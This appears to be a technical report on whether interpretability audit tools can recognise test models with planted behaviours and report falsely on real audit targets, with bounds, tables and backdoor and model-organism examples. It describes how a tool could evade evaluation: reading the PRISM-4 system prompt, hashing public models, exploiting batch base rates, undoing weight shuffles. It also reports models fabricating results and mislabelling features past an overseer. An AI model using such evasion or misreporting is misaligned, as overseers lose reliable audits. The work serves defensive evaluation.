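# Whether interpretability test models with planted structure can be told apart from real audit targets

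## Testing interpretability tools on models with known answers

Interpretability research studies what a neural network has learned and how it computes its outputs. An interpretability tool is software that takes a trained model and returns a report on it, such as a label for an internal component, a diagram of the parts that carry out a task, or a sentence like "this model flatters its users". Auditors want these tools to find behaviours that a developer did not intend or that a model conceals. Before relying on a tool, they need to know whether its reports are right. The usual way to find out is to run it on test models, also called ground-truth models, in which somebody has deliberately planted a structure or behaviour so that the right answer is known. A real target is a model that needs an audit because people use it or soon will, and whose inner workings nobody knows. Success on test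 models is evidence about real targets only if the tool works the same way on both.

### Reports without an answer key

A network's weights are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe mechanistic interpretability as the study of how weights and activations relate to the model's behaviour. One of its tools, the probe, is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and a person or a language model then labels the entries. Circuit discovery looks for the subset of components and connections that carries out a given computation.

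None of these reports comes with a design document to compare it with. Developers specify how a model learns, as Barez and colleagues put it, but not what it learns. Some checks are still possible. If a tool claims that a set of components $S$ produces a behaviour $B$, an experimenter can ablate $S$, which means overwriting its activations with neutral values, and measure how much of the behaviour disappears:

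$$\text{Necessity}(S,B) = 1 - \frac{\text{average performance on } B \text{ with } S \text{ ablated}}{\text{average performance on } B \text{ with the model intact}}$$

A score near 1 supports the claim. A companion score for sufficiency measures how much of the behaviour survives when everything except $S$ is ablated. But both scores need an $S$ that the tool has identified and a $B$ that the auditor has already thought of. Neither can be computed when the report reads "no hidden behaviour found", even though a decision to release a model might rest on that report.

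Human experts' explanations can be wrong, so they cannot serve as an answer key either. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared an automated system's output with published expert explanations of six circuits. In some of the disagreements, the evidence went against the experts. For example, one attention head (a component that moves information between word positions) in the small language model Pythia-160M had been labelled a "previous-token head", but on 150 text samples it gave the most attention to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

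### Four kinds of test model

Compiled transformers are the test models whose inner workings are known most completely. A transformer is the type of network behind current language models, and *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a human-readable program directly into a transformer's weights, without training. One of the example programs computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". The compiled model holds two working variables, one for whether the current character is an "x" and one for the running fraction. An experimenter knows where each is stored, so a tool that describes the model differently is wrong. Lindner and colleagues also compiled programs for sorting and for checking parentheses, and they concede that the resulting models are not necessarily realistic.

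Semi-synthetic transformers, such as those in the InterpBench collection, are a step closer to ordinary ones. They are trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure that changes weights little by little to reduce error, but under constraints that force the network to implement a circuit the experimenter chose. The experimenter knows which components must implement the circuit, but not the exact weights that training will produce.

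Backdoored models come from security research. A backdoor, or trojan, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *What Do You See?* (2020) describes how to plant one in an image classifier. The experimenter stamps a trigger onto some training images according to $x' = (1-M)\cdot x + M\cdot\Delta$, where $M$ marks the trigger's location and $\Delta$ is its pattern, and gives all the stamped images the same false label. The trained network then misclassifies stamped images and classifies the rest as usual. Because the trigger's location is known, the paper could compare it with the regions highlighted by seven explanation methods. Triggers can be subtler than a stamp. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), one network learned to label any picture containing a fork as a cicada, and the tools under test had to rediscover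 the fork. The paper warns that rediscovering triggers provides some evidence about a tool but is not a sufficient measure of its value. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes the same kind of experiment on a question-answering model. It used sparse autoencoders with 16,384 dictionary entries for each of twelve layers, and ran them on inputs with the trigger, without it, and with a false trigger as a control.

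The test models closest to real audit targets are model organisms, language models that researchers deliberately train to show a specific behaviour. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained one with a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) produced 56 more in *AuditBench*. They fine-tuned the openly available Llama 3.3 70B Instruct (that is, trained it further on a small, specialised dataset) to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a state. Some of the models learned from chat transcripts that demonstrate the behaviour, others from documents that describe it. All of them were then trained not to confess. Researchers know what behaviour each model was trained to show, but which weights produce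 it is as unclear as in any other language model.

### A tool that works only on tests

Suppose that a company asks an AI system to write an audit tool. An evaluator runs the tool on twenty test models and it names the planted behaviour in every one. The company then runs it on the model it is about to release, and the report says that the model is clean. That may be so. It may also be that somewhere in the tool's code, or in the weights of a network that the tool uses, there is a step $C$ which estimates whether the model under examination is a test. If $A$ is a competent and accurate analysis, the whole tool $T$ then works like this on a model $m$:

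$$T(m) = \begin{cases} A(m) & \text{if } C(m) = \text{test}\\ \text{"clean"} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Twenty passes show that $A$ works. They never reach the second line.

The tool builder (whoever supplies the tool) could be a person, a company or an AI system. A company might want its own product to pass. An AI system might share goals with the model under audit. That motive is more speculative, but AI systems could plausibly build such tools. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) already let AI agents evolve models for analysing tables of numbers, guided by an automated interpretability score. Those models are not audit tools, but the arrangement is similar because an agent writes the software and a test determines which versions are kept. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026)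 write that current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, but when a human expert played the saboteur, auditors did little better than chance at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones.

A short search of preprints and the web, using four queries, found no experiment in which anyone built a tool of this kind and tried to catch it, though a longer search might. The nearest case is in *Deceptive Automated Interpretability*, where Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín (2025) instructed language models to mislabel the entries of a sparse autoencoder. The labels got past an overseer model while still scoring well for accuracy, but the models did not distinguish tests from real targets. The full threat is therefore still a hypothesis. Its parts have some support, but nobody appears to have observed them together.

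Reasons to distrust the party that supplies an explanation predate AI-written software. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refused loan to an applicant who may sue. The bank has no incentive to reveal the truth, and because a complicated decision function has no single correct explanation, it can choose among many defensible ones. The paper's experiments support this for common methods that score how much each input contributed to a decision. Two classifiers that agreed on 94% of their predictions received different explanations for a case on which they agreed. In another experiment, the explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier after training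 on random labels.

Bordt and colleagues conclude from this that the examiner, not the system's creator, should design and run the tests. They also advise an examiner who can query the system to ignore the explanations and examine the system's decisions directly. That advice suits a loan model with a few dozen inputs better than a language model, where an auditor cannot try every possible text in search of a trigger and so still needs tools that examine the model's internals. Their first conclusion still applies to language models. Test models with known answers let the examiner control the test instead of the builder, but the builder regains that control if the tool can recognise the test models.

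### Deliberate recognition and innocent overfitting

A tool can fail in the same pattern even when nobody acts in bad faith. A developer might try fifty settings of a tool and keep the one that scores best on the available test models. If those models all went through the same short burst of extra training, the best-scoring setting may be the one most sensitive to traces of that training. The tool would then be overfitted to artefacts of the tests, because it would find planted behaviours by a trait that only planted behaviours have.

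The usual precaution is to tune tools on some models and test them on others. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models for tool development, covering six of the 14 behaviours. This limits the risk that a tool has adapted to particular models or behaviours. It does less to stop a tool from relying on artefacts of the production process, since the other 44 models came from the same pipeline and may well share those artefacts.

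To an evaluator, a tool overfitted to test models looks the same as one deliberately built to fail on real targets. Both are accurate on test models and inaccurate on real targets, but the evaluator has only the first figure. Even if a missed behaviour later comes to light in a deployed model, the gap in accuracy alone does not show whether the builder intended it. More lifelike test models help an honest developer close the gap, but a dishonest builder will look for whatever differences remain. A dishonest builder can also make the tool miss exactly the behaviour that matters, whereas the failures caused by overfitting are haphazard.

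### What the tool can inspect

How easily a tool can recognise a test depends on what the evaluator gives it.

| Access | What the tool receives | How a test might stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The model's answers to chosen inputs | Answers match those of a known test model |
| Activations | Intermediate numbers for chosen inputs | Planting has left a trace even on unrelated text |
| Weights | Every parameter of the model | The numbers have a regularity that ordinary training does not produce |
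| Reference model | The model from which the target was fine-tuned | The difference between the two is small and has a single theme |
| File names and settings | Paths, configuration files, system prompts | The name of a benchmark appears |

The levels of access overlap, because anyone who has the weights can run the model and so also has its activations and answers. Many useful tools need less access. Of those that Sheshadri and colleagues tried, one only supplies the first words of the model's answer to see how the model continues, while others read or alter activations.

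The last row of the table concerns the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation. During audits, the AuditBench models run under a system prompt that tells them they are PRISM-4 from Nexus Research. No real product has that name. A tool that can read the prompt can therefore detect the test with one line of code, and a tool with query access could do so by asking the model who it is.

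Public release makes test models even easier to recognize. Sheshadri and colleagues published their models together with the training data. Anyone can download the files, compute a hash of each, and store the hashes in a list inside the tool. A hash is a short fingerprint that depends only on a file's contents, so renaming the file does not change it. Saving the weights in another numerical format does change it, but comparing a few thousand weights with the public copy would still identify the model. A tool that can only query the model could instead compare its answers with a handful stored from the public copy. These checks require no interpretability research, and they apply to all four kinds of test model once they are public.

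If the tool contains a language model, the list may come from that model's memory, without a builder writing it. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1, the model inside their automated system, about a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, an ordinary model with nothing planted in it. Claude recited individual attention heads and their functions without running any experiment. During the analysis, it had not mentioned that it recognised the task. Claude probably did not rely on memory alone, because accuracy fell sharply once the researchers replaced most of the experimental data with noise. Accuracy fell little at lower noise levels, which could mean either that Claude was falling back on memory or that it could still read the signal.

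Recognising that a model is a test is separate from identifying the behaviour planted in it, which is the purpose of the audit. The name PRISM-4 is enough to identify a test model, but it doesn't rule out any of the 14 behaviours. A tool can also correctly report flattery without detecting whether someone planted it, since ordinary chatbots flatter too. The dishonest tool in the example above has to do both, because once it recognises a test model it must print a correct report. For public test models, a lookup table is enough. The builder can list each model's fingerprint alongside its behaviour, which is plain from the published training data. The tool would then score perfectly on those models with no ability to analyse anything. Private test models would defeat the table, but not a tool that detects traces of the planting itself.

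## What a passed test proves if the tool can recognise tests

If a tool can recognise even private test models, the worth of a passed test depends on how much the population of test models differs from the population of real targets. The theorems below are published. The worked numbers are this report's own calculations to illustrate the theorems, and don't describe any actual tool.

Let $P$ be the distribution from which an evaluator draws test models, and $Q$ the distribution from which real targets come. "Model" here covers everything the tool receives, including the system prompt and the file names. Assume also that two identical models always have the same correct report. This holds if the tool is asked "Does this model flatter its users?" but not if it is asked "Did somebody plant the flattery?", because two identical sets of weights could have different histories.

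### From an error rate on tests to an error rate on real targets

Collect all the models on which the tool's report is wrong into a set $E$. The tool's error rate on tests is $P(E)$, the probability that a model drawn from $P$ falls in that set, and its error rate on real targets is $Q(E)$. The two rates can differ by no more than the total variation distance between the distributions:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

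To find this distance, one looks through every possible set $A$ of models for the set whose probability differs most between $P$ and $Q$. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no model in common. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, describe it equivalently as the fraction of probability that would have to move to make $P$ look like $Q$. Since $E$ is one of the sets in the search,

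$$Q(E) \le P(E) + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

Machine learning has a familiar bound of this kind for cases such as a spam filter trained on one person's mail and used on another's. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) proved that the error on the new data is at most the sum of the error on the old data, a distance between the two data distributions, and a term for any disagreement about what counts as correct. The last term is zero when the correct report depends only on the model. Their distance is twice the total variation, but by the argument above, the factor of two is unnecessary for reports that are simply right or wrong.

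The bound needs an error rate on tests, which may be above zero even if the tool has made no errors so far. Surgeons face the same problem with complications they have not yet seen. If the true rate is $p$, a run of $n$ cases without a complication has probability $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend $3/n$ as the upper 95% confidence limit for $n$ above 30. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of 100 patients, for whom the limit is 3%.

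A tool that makes no mistake on 100 independent tests has a test error of at most about 3%, with 95% confidence. If the distance between tests and real targets is 0.3, the tool's error on real targets could be as high as 33%. For the company's audit tool in the earlier example, which passed twenty tests, the limits at the same distance are about 14% on tests and 44% on real targets.

A tool can fail as often as these limits allow. Suppose that 70% of real targets come from the same distribution as the tests, while the other 30% were trained with a method that leaves an unmistakable mark and was never used on a test model. The distance between the two distributions is then 0.3. A tool that is right about the first group and wrong about the second passes every test and fails on 30% of real targets. A builder who knows where the distributions differ can put all of the tool's errors there. Nothing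 in particular would concentrate an honest builder's errors in that region, so the gap between their tool's error rates on tests and on real targets will usually be much smaller than the bound allows.

If the tool can only query the model, the calculation needs one correction. Two models may give the same answers to every query the tool sends and still differ on a trigger it never tries, so the answers no longer determine the correct report. The distance therefore has to cover the answers and the correct report together. Comparing the answers alone would make the tests look closer to real targets than they are.

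### What classifiers can establish about the distance

Nobody knows the total variation distance between any collection of test models and the models that companies deploy. A classifier can put a lower limit on it. An experimenter trains the classifier on some models of each kind and then tries it on fresh ones. Let $\alpha$ be the recognition rate, the share of test models that it correctly labels as tests, and $\beta$ the false recognition rate, the share of real targets that it wrongly labels as tests. Its balanced accuracy $a$ is the average of its accuracy on the two kinds, $(\alpha + 1 - \beta)/2$. The models that it labels "test" form a set with probability $\alpha$ under $P$ and $\beta$ under $Q$, so

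$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \ge \alpha - \beta = 2a - 1.$$

A balanced accuracy of 65% therefore proves a distance of at least 0.3, and 95% proves at least 0.9. The same conversion works for any measured accuracy, including those of the backdoor classifiers described below. Michel and Näf note that the rule gives the exact distance only for the best possible classifier. They also give a correction for small samples. If a classifier is right about 45 of 50 fresh test models and 45 of 50 fresh real targets, the raw figure is 0.8, and the correction lowers it to about 0.7 at 95% confidence.

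A small distance between the two distributions also limits how well a tool can recognise tests. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives the lowest possible error when guessing which of two equally likely distributions produced an observation as $\frac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{TV})$, where TV is the total variation distance between them. At a distance of 0.3, even the best possible recogniser would be wrong about 35% of the time. An evaluator who knew that the distance was that small could be somewhat reassured.

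A classifier's failure to separate test models from real audit targets doesn't prove that they can't be told apart, because a better classifier might succeed. Sometimes a small change is enough. Michel and Näf generated 10,000 points from one distribution and 10,000 from a copy in which 1% of the points came from somewhere else. A standard classifier with the usual cutoff of 0.5 found no significant difference (p = 0.65). When they raised the cutoff to 0.7, the same classifier flagged 75 points from the altered copy and 13 from the original, a difference that chance would very rarely produce (p = 0.0009). In other cases the classifier has the wrong form. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two intermingled samples that a straight-line boundary cannot separate but a curved one separates fairly well.

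Public test models are an extreme case. Suppose an evaluator always draws from the same 56 downloadable models. If the planting left no common trace, a classifier trained on half of them might do no better than chance on the other half. The distance to real targets would still be 1, because no company is going to deploy a model with exactly those weights, and a tool with a list of the 56 models' fingerprints could tell every test model from a real target.

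More data will not close the gap. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) proves that, for distributions over $n$ possible values, any test that uses far fewer than $n^{2/3}$ samples will fail to tell some pair of clearly different distributions from an identical pair. If the evaluator recorded only 100 yes-or-no features of each model, $n$ would be $2^{100}$ and the test would need roughly $10^{20}$ models. *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning* (2020) calls the exponential number of samples needed in the general case "clearly unrealistic" and instead develops methods for distributions with a known structure. The hard pairs in such proofs are artificial, and real collections of models may well be easier to tell apart, but an evaluator has no guarantee that they are.

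Assumptions about the tool can give an upper limit. Ben-David and colleagues replace the total variation with a smaller distance that counts only the differences a chosen family of classifiers could detect, and show how to estimate it from finite samples. For classifiers that apply a cutoff to a weighted sum of nine measurements, their formula requires about 47,000 models of each kind to estimate the distance to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The formula covers the worst case, so fewer might be enough, but AuditBench has 56. The approach also suits honest developers better than dishonest ones. If an evaluator knows that a tool is a simple probe, any accidental overfitting must take a form that a simple probe can express, but a builder who hides a recognition step can give it any form. Cryptographic versions of the bound instead assume a limit on the builder's computing time.

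Without such an assumption, experiments can show that test models are recognisable but can never rule it out. If many classifiers fail to recognise them, that is still useful evidence that recognition is hard with the obvious methods.

### Passing many tests in a row

The dishonest tool $T$ from the earlier example prints "clean" unless it recognises a test. It escapes detection with probability $\alpha$ on one test model with a planted flaw, and with probability $\alpha^n$ on $n$ independent tests.

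| Recognition rate $\alpha$ | Escapes 20 tests | Escapes 100 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 2,995 |

Srivastava obtains the same formula for a related problem, in which a single model misbehaves on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and an evaluator has to find one of them. The two problems are equivalent when $\varepsilon = 1-\alpha$. The evaluator needs about $\ln(1/\eta)/\varepsilon$ tests, where $\eta$ is the acceptable chance of missing the misbehaviour, so a slip rate ten times lower requires ten times as many tests.

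Cleverer analysis of the same test results does not help much. Srivastava proves a lower bound on the error of any estimate based on them. Suppose an evaluator must estimate how often a tool misreports on flawed real targets after seeing 20 test results. The tool either has $\alpha = 0.99$ and misreports on 95% of those targets, or it never misreports, and the evaluator does not know which. Whatever method the evaluator uses, the average error will be at least 19 percentage points in one of the two cases.

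However, a recogniser that catches nearly all tests must also mistake some real targets for tests, because $\alpha - \beta$ cannot exceed the total variation distance. The tool reports accurately on those targets. If the distance is 0.3 and the builder wants $\alpha = 0.99$, then $\beta$ is at least 0.69, and the tool can misreport on at most 31% of real targets. At a distance of 0.9, it can misreport on up to 91%.

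Balanced accuracy is therefore a poor guide to danger. For example, a sign might never occur in test models but occur in 10% of real targets. A tool that misreports only when it finds the sign has a recognition rate of 100% and a false recognition rate of 90%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 55%. An experimenter could easily dismiss a classifier that weak, but the tool would pass any number of tests and misreport on one real target in ten. If the tool's builder wants to protect only one product, the tool needs to recognise only that product and can report accurately on every other model.

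The survival formula assumes that one wrong report exposes the tool. In practice, evaluators have to allow some errors because honest tools make mistakes too, and a dishonest tool's slips can be mistaken for these. If an evaluator accepts up to two misses in 20 tests, a dishonest tool with a recognition rate of 0.9 passes with probability 68%, up from 12% when no misses are allowed.

The formula also assumes that tests are independent, but tests produced by one training recipe are not. One such recipe uses *synthetic documents*, which are texts that a language model writes to present a falsehood as true, so that another model comes to believe it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that asking a model trained in this way whether it holds any surprising beliefs often brings out the planted falsehood. This happened because the training documents tended to present the falsehood as surprising. Where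 the documents for different test models share this tendency, a tool that has learned to ask this question may recognise the twentieth model as easily as the first.

Suppose a tool recognises every model from 90% of recipes and no model from the rest, so its average recognition rate is 0.9. If an evaluator tests 20 models, the tool goes undetected with probability 12% when each model's recipe is chosen independently at random, but 90% when all 20 come from one randomly chosen recipe, the same as after a single test. Reusing recipes also loosens the error limits from the surgeons' rule. In the worst case, 100 clean passes spread over five recipes count as only five independent passes, which leave an upper limit of 45% on the test error.

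Some evidence suggests that results do cluster by recipe. Sheshadri and colleagues found that audit success varied greatly with the training technique. Models trained on documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and stronger training against confession made audits harder. The researchers measured how often an auditing agent found the behaviour, which is different from recognising a test, but a sign that helps with one could well help with the other. Their 56 models therefore probably provide less evidence than 56 independent tests would. Adding models made with new recipes would provide more evidence than using an old recipe to install new behaviours.

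### The planted flaw as a giveaway

Even a test model with no artefacts has one conspicuous feature, the flaw itself. Let $t$ be the share of tests among all the models that a tool examines, let every test contain a planted flaw, and let $f$ be the share of real targets with such a flaw. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flawed model is a test is

$$\Pr(\text{test} \mid \text{flaw}) = \frac{t}{t + (1-t)f}.$$

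If every test has a planted flaw, half of all targets are tests and 1% of real targets are flawed, then a flawed target has a 99% chance of being a test. If only 1% of targets are tests, the chance is about 50%. A tool that is good at finding flaws is therefore also good at recognising tests, even without any information about how people make test models. Flaws identify tests most clearly in collections such as AuditBench, where every model has an implanted behaviour.

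It also makes the simplest version of the bound useless. If every test model has a planted flaw and 1% of real targets have a flaw, the distance between $P$ and $Q$ is at least 0.99, however lifelike the evaluator makes the tests. A classifier that separates planted models from clean ones may only be detecting the flaw. The overall error rate on real targets is also a poor measure of safety, because a tool that prints "clean" for every model would be right about 99% of them and miss every flaw.

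On its own, though, the flaw is a harmless cue. A tool that treated every flawed model as a test would report all the flaws it found, real ones included, which is just what the evaluator wants. To do damage, it needs some further sign that separates models with planted flaws from real targets with the same flaw. Let $Q_F$ be the distribution of real targets that have the flaw. The useful form of the bound is then

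$$\text{miss rate on flawed real targets} \le \text{miss rate on tests} + \mathrm{TV}(P, Q_F).$$

Test models therefore have to resemble real targets with the same flaw. Resembling an ordinary clean model is the wrong goal.

A tool that remembers earlier audits can still use the base rate of flaws to tell tests from real audits. Suppose evaluators test in batches in which every model is flawed. A flawed model that follows a run of clean ones is then almost certainly a real target, so the tool can misreport on it with little risk of being caught. One remedy is to erase the tool's memory after each audit, provided that nothing else reveals the batch.

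The other remedy is to match the base rate, but this takes many more models. At a rate of 1%, a batch with 20 planted flaws needs 2,000 models, 1,980 of them padding. Catching a tool with a recognition rate of 0.99 takes about 300 planted models, and so a batch of about 30,000. Scattering the tests among genuine audits takes about as many models, since each test needs 99 real targets to keep the rate at 1%, and few organisations have enough real targets. Ordinary public models would be easier to use as padding, but nobody can be sure that they are free of flaws.

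Matching the base rate disguises a batch of tests, but rarer tests have a second drawback, which is that they make it less risky for the tool to misreport a flawed model. When half of all targets are tests, a flawed model is 100 times as likely to be a test as a real target, so a cautious builder would want very strong evidence that it is real before letting the tool misreport. When 1% are tests, the odds are about even, and weak evidence would be enough.

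### Real targets with confirmed flaws

Measuring the distance between $P$ and $Q_F$ would require real models with confirmed flaws, and there are few of these. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) proposes openly available models from Chinese developers as one source. These models, including Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax, often refuse to answer questions or give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. They occasionally answer correctly, which indicates that they have the knowledge but training suppresses it. The paper warns that models trained to deceive may be poor stand-ins for such cases, because an implanted behaviour can be narrowly localised and easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the tool being tested.

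To build an answer key, Casademunt and colleagues generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and set aside ten of those for tuning. For the other 90, they extracted more than 1,500 facts from the answers of GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, and had another model verify them. Researchers can use the key for real tests of tools. For instance, asking a censored model to judge its own answers detected falsehoods almost as well as asking an uncensored one. But the key covers only what the models say, so it cannot confirm a report about their internal workings.

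Evaluators also cannot specify how such models behave. Casademunt and colleagues considered another DeepSeek model but dropped it because it produced falsehoods much less often than the original. Developers also train models to censor, so censorship may be a fair example of a concealed loyalty but a less good one of a flaw that arises by accident.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the cause of an accidental behaviour in ChatGPT. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and OpenAI investigated after a further increase with GPT-5.4. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward signal for the product's "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other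 modes. The case is an almost ideal target for an audit tool because nobody planted the behaviour and the developer knows its cause. However, the behaviour is a verbal tic, so finding it would be little evidence that a tool can find concealed or dangerous behaviour.

Casademunt and colleagues mention two more serious examples. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 invented a report of search results that it knew the user could not check, and OpenAI's o3 claimed to have completed tasks that it had not done. Each example is a single model with its own history. If an evaluator assembled five such models and the tool found every flaw in them, the evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence only that the tool misses fewer than 45% of flaws like these, assuming the five were a random sample. Five models are also far too few to train a classifier that separates planted flaws from real ones, and the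 published cases are now as easy to recognise as any public test model.

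## Theoretical results on tests that cannot be recognised

For some arithmetic problems, an examiner can test an untrusted program with queries that have exactly the same distribution as the real queries. The examiner's method guarantees this match, so nobody has to measure it. Neural networks have no obvious equivalent, and the reasons help explain which disguises for test models can work.

### Checking a program without an answer key

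Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, introduced the program checker, a second program that decides whether an untrusted program gave the right output on a particular input. The checker may query the untrusted program on other inputs. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains how Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld divided the task between two procedures. A self-tester estimates how often the program errs on random inputs. A self-corrector uses a program that is right on most inputs to compute the right answer on any input. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* compares self-testing with detecting errors in a coded message and self-correcting with repairing them.

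Suppose that $f$ multiplies a number by 7 and keeps the remainder after division by 101, and that an untrusted program $g$ is meant to compute it. The function is linear, which means that $f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y)$, with all sums taken modulo 101. For any number $r$, therefore,

$$f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r).$$

An examiner who wants $f(20)$ might draw $r = 63$ at random from 0 to 100 and ask the program for $g(83)$ and $g(63)$. The correct answers are 76 and 37, and their difference is 39, which is the remainder when 140 is divided by 101. The query $r$ is uniformly random because the examiner drew it that way, and so is $x+r$, because each value from 0 to 100 comes from exactly one $r$. *SelfTestingCorrecting* states the general property that adding a random element to any fixed element gives a random element. A builder who wants a wrong answer only for 20 gains little, since the program receives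 the query 20 for only two of the 101 possible values of $r$.

The method also works if the program makes many mistakes. If $g$ is wrong on one input in five, the chance that either of the two answers is wrong is at most 2/5, so their difference is right at least 3/5 of the time. The examiner can repeat the procedure 101 times with fresh values of $r$ and take the most common result, which will be wrong with probability at most about 2%.

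The method works only if the program does not remember earlier queries. It relies on random self-reducibility, which *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) defines as requiring each query to be uniform, but not requiring the queries to be independent of each other. A program that remembered both 83 and 63 could subtract them and recover 20.

The examiner still has to establish that $g$ is right on most inputs, and can do so without knowing any correct answers. One test draws random $x_1$ and $x_2$ and checks whether $g(x_1) + g(x_2) = g(x_1+x_2)$. A program that always prints 0 would pass, so a second test checks whether adding 1 to a random input adds 7 to the output. For multiplying two numbers modulo a third, Warmbrand's thresholds work out at about 5,050 rounds of the first test and 140 of the second. With 95% confidence, these rounds pass a program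 that is wrong on fewer than one input in 864 and fail one that is wrong on more than one in 16.

The examiner does not need an efficient way to compute the function. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) describes an extension by Richard Lipton to polynomials of degree $n$. The examiner picks a random direction $r$ and queries the program at $x+r, x+2r, \ldots, x+(n+1)r$. Along this line the function is a polynomial in one variable, so $n+1$ values determine it, and the examiner can calculate its value at $x$. The method applies to the permanent of a matrix, a relative of the determinant that no known algorithm computes efficiently. An audit has the same difficulty, because nobody can compute the correct report on a real target.

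### What an audit would need

In an audit, $x$ would be the real target and $g$ would be the tool. The evaluator would have to turn the target into several models, each looking on its own like a random test model, and work out the correct report on the target from the correct reports on those models.

Hiding the target and keeping the report correct are each easy to do alone. An unaltered copy of the target keeps the report correct but does not hide the target. If the weights are whole numbers in a fixed range, an evaluator can hide the target perfectly by adding a random number to each weight and wrapping around at the end of the range. The resulting weights are uniformly random, but the network then outputs noise, and the evaluator learns nothing about the target from a report on whether that noise flatters users. Subtraction recovers $f(x)$ because $f$ is linear, but there is no similar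 identity that anyone could use to recover the answer to "Does this model flatter its users?"

A test on graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines, is a possible model for a compromise. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one produces the other. To check a program's output that two graphs are not isomorphic, an examiner picks one at random, shuffles its labels and has the program identify which graph it came from. If the graphs are isomorphic, the shuffled graph has the same distribution whichever one the examiner picked, so the program can only guess. Its chance of being right in all of 20 rounds is then less than one in a million. Shuffling removes everything about a graph except its structure, and an evaluator can apply a similar procedure to a neural network.

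### Changing the weights without changing the behaviour

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) writes the feed-forward layer of a transformer, which processes each word position separately, as

$$FF(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.$$

The rows of $W_1$ produce the hidden units, $\phi$ acts on each hidden unit separately, and $W_2$ combines the results. Reordering the hidden units changes nothing as long as the columns of $W_2$ move with the rows of $W_1$ and the entries of $b_1$. Take a network with no constants $b_1$ and $b_2$, in which $\phi$ is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

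$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -2\end{pmatrix} \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad W_1' = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2' = \begin{pmatrix}-2 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (2, 1), the hidden units on the left are 4 and 6, and the output is 4 − 12 = −8. On the right they are 6 and 4, and the output is −12 + 4 = −8. The two networks agree on every other input too. A layer with 1,000 hidden units has about $10^{2567}$ such orderings, so a list of file hashes would no longer identify a public test model once its units are shuffled. But a builder can easily undo the shuffling by having the tool sort the hidden units by the size of their incoming weights, which puts every shuffled copy in the same order.

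Rotating a transformer's residual stream hides more. The residual stream is the running vector of numbers at each word position, which every layer reads and adds its output to. Before a layer reads the vector, many models apply RMSNorm, which divides it by the root mean square of its entries. Rotation does not change a vector's length, so rotating before or after normalising gives the same result. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses this fact to rotate the whole stream. Every matrix that writes to the stream applies the rotation, and every matrix that reads from it applies the reverse. *ARO* (2026) adds that the computation changes unless the same rotation is used throughout the input embeddings, all the layers and the output head.

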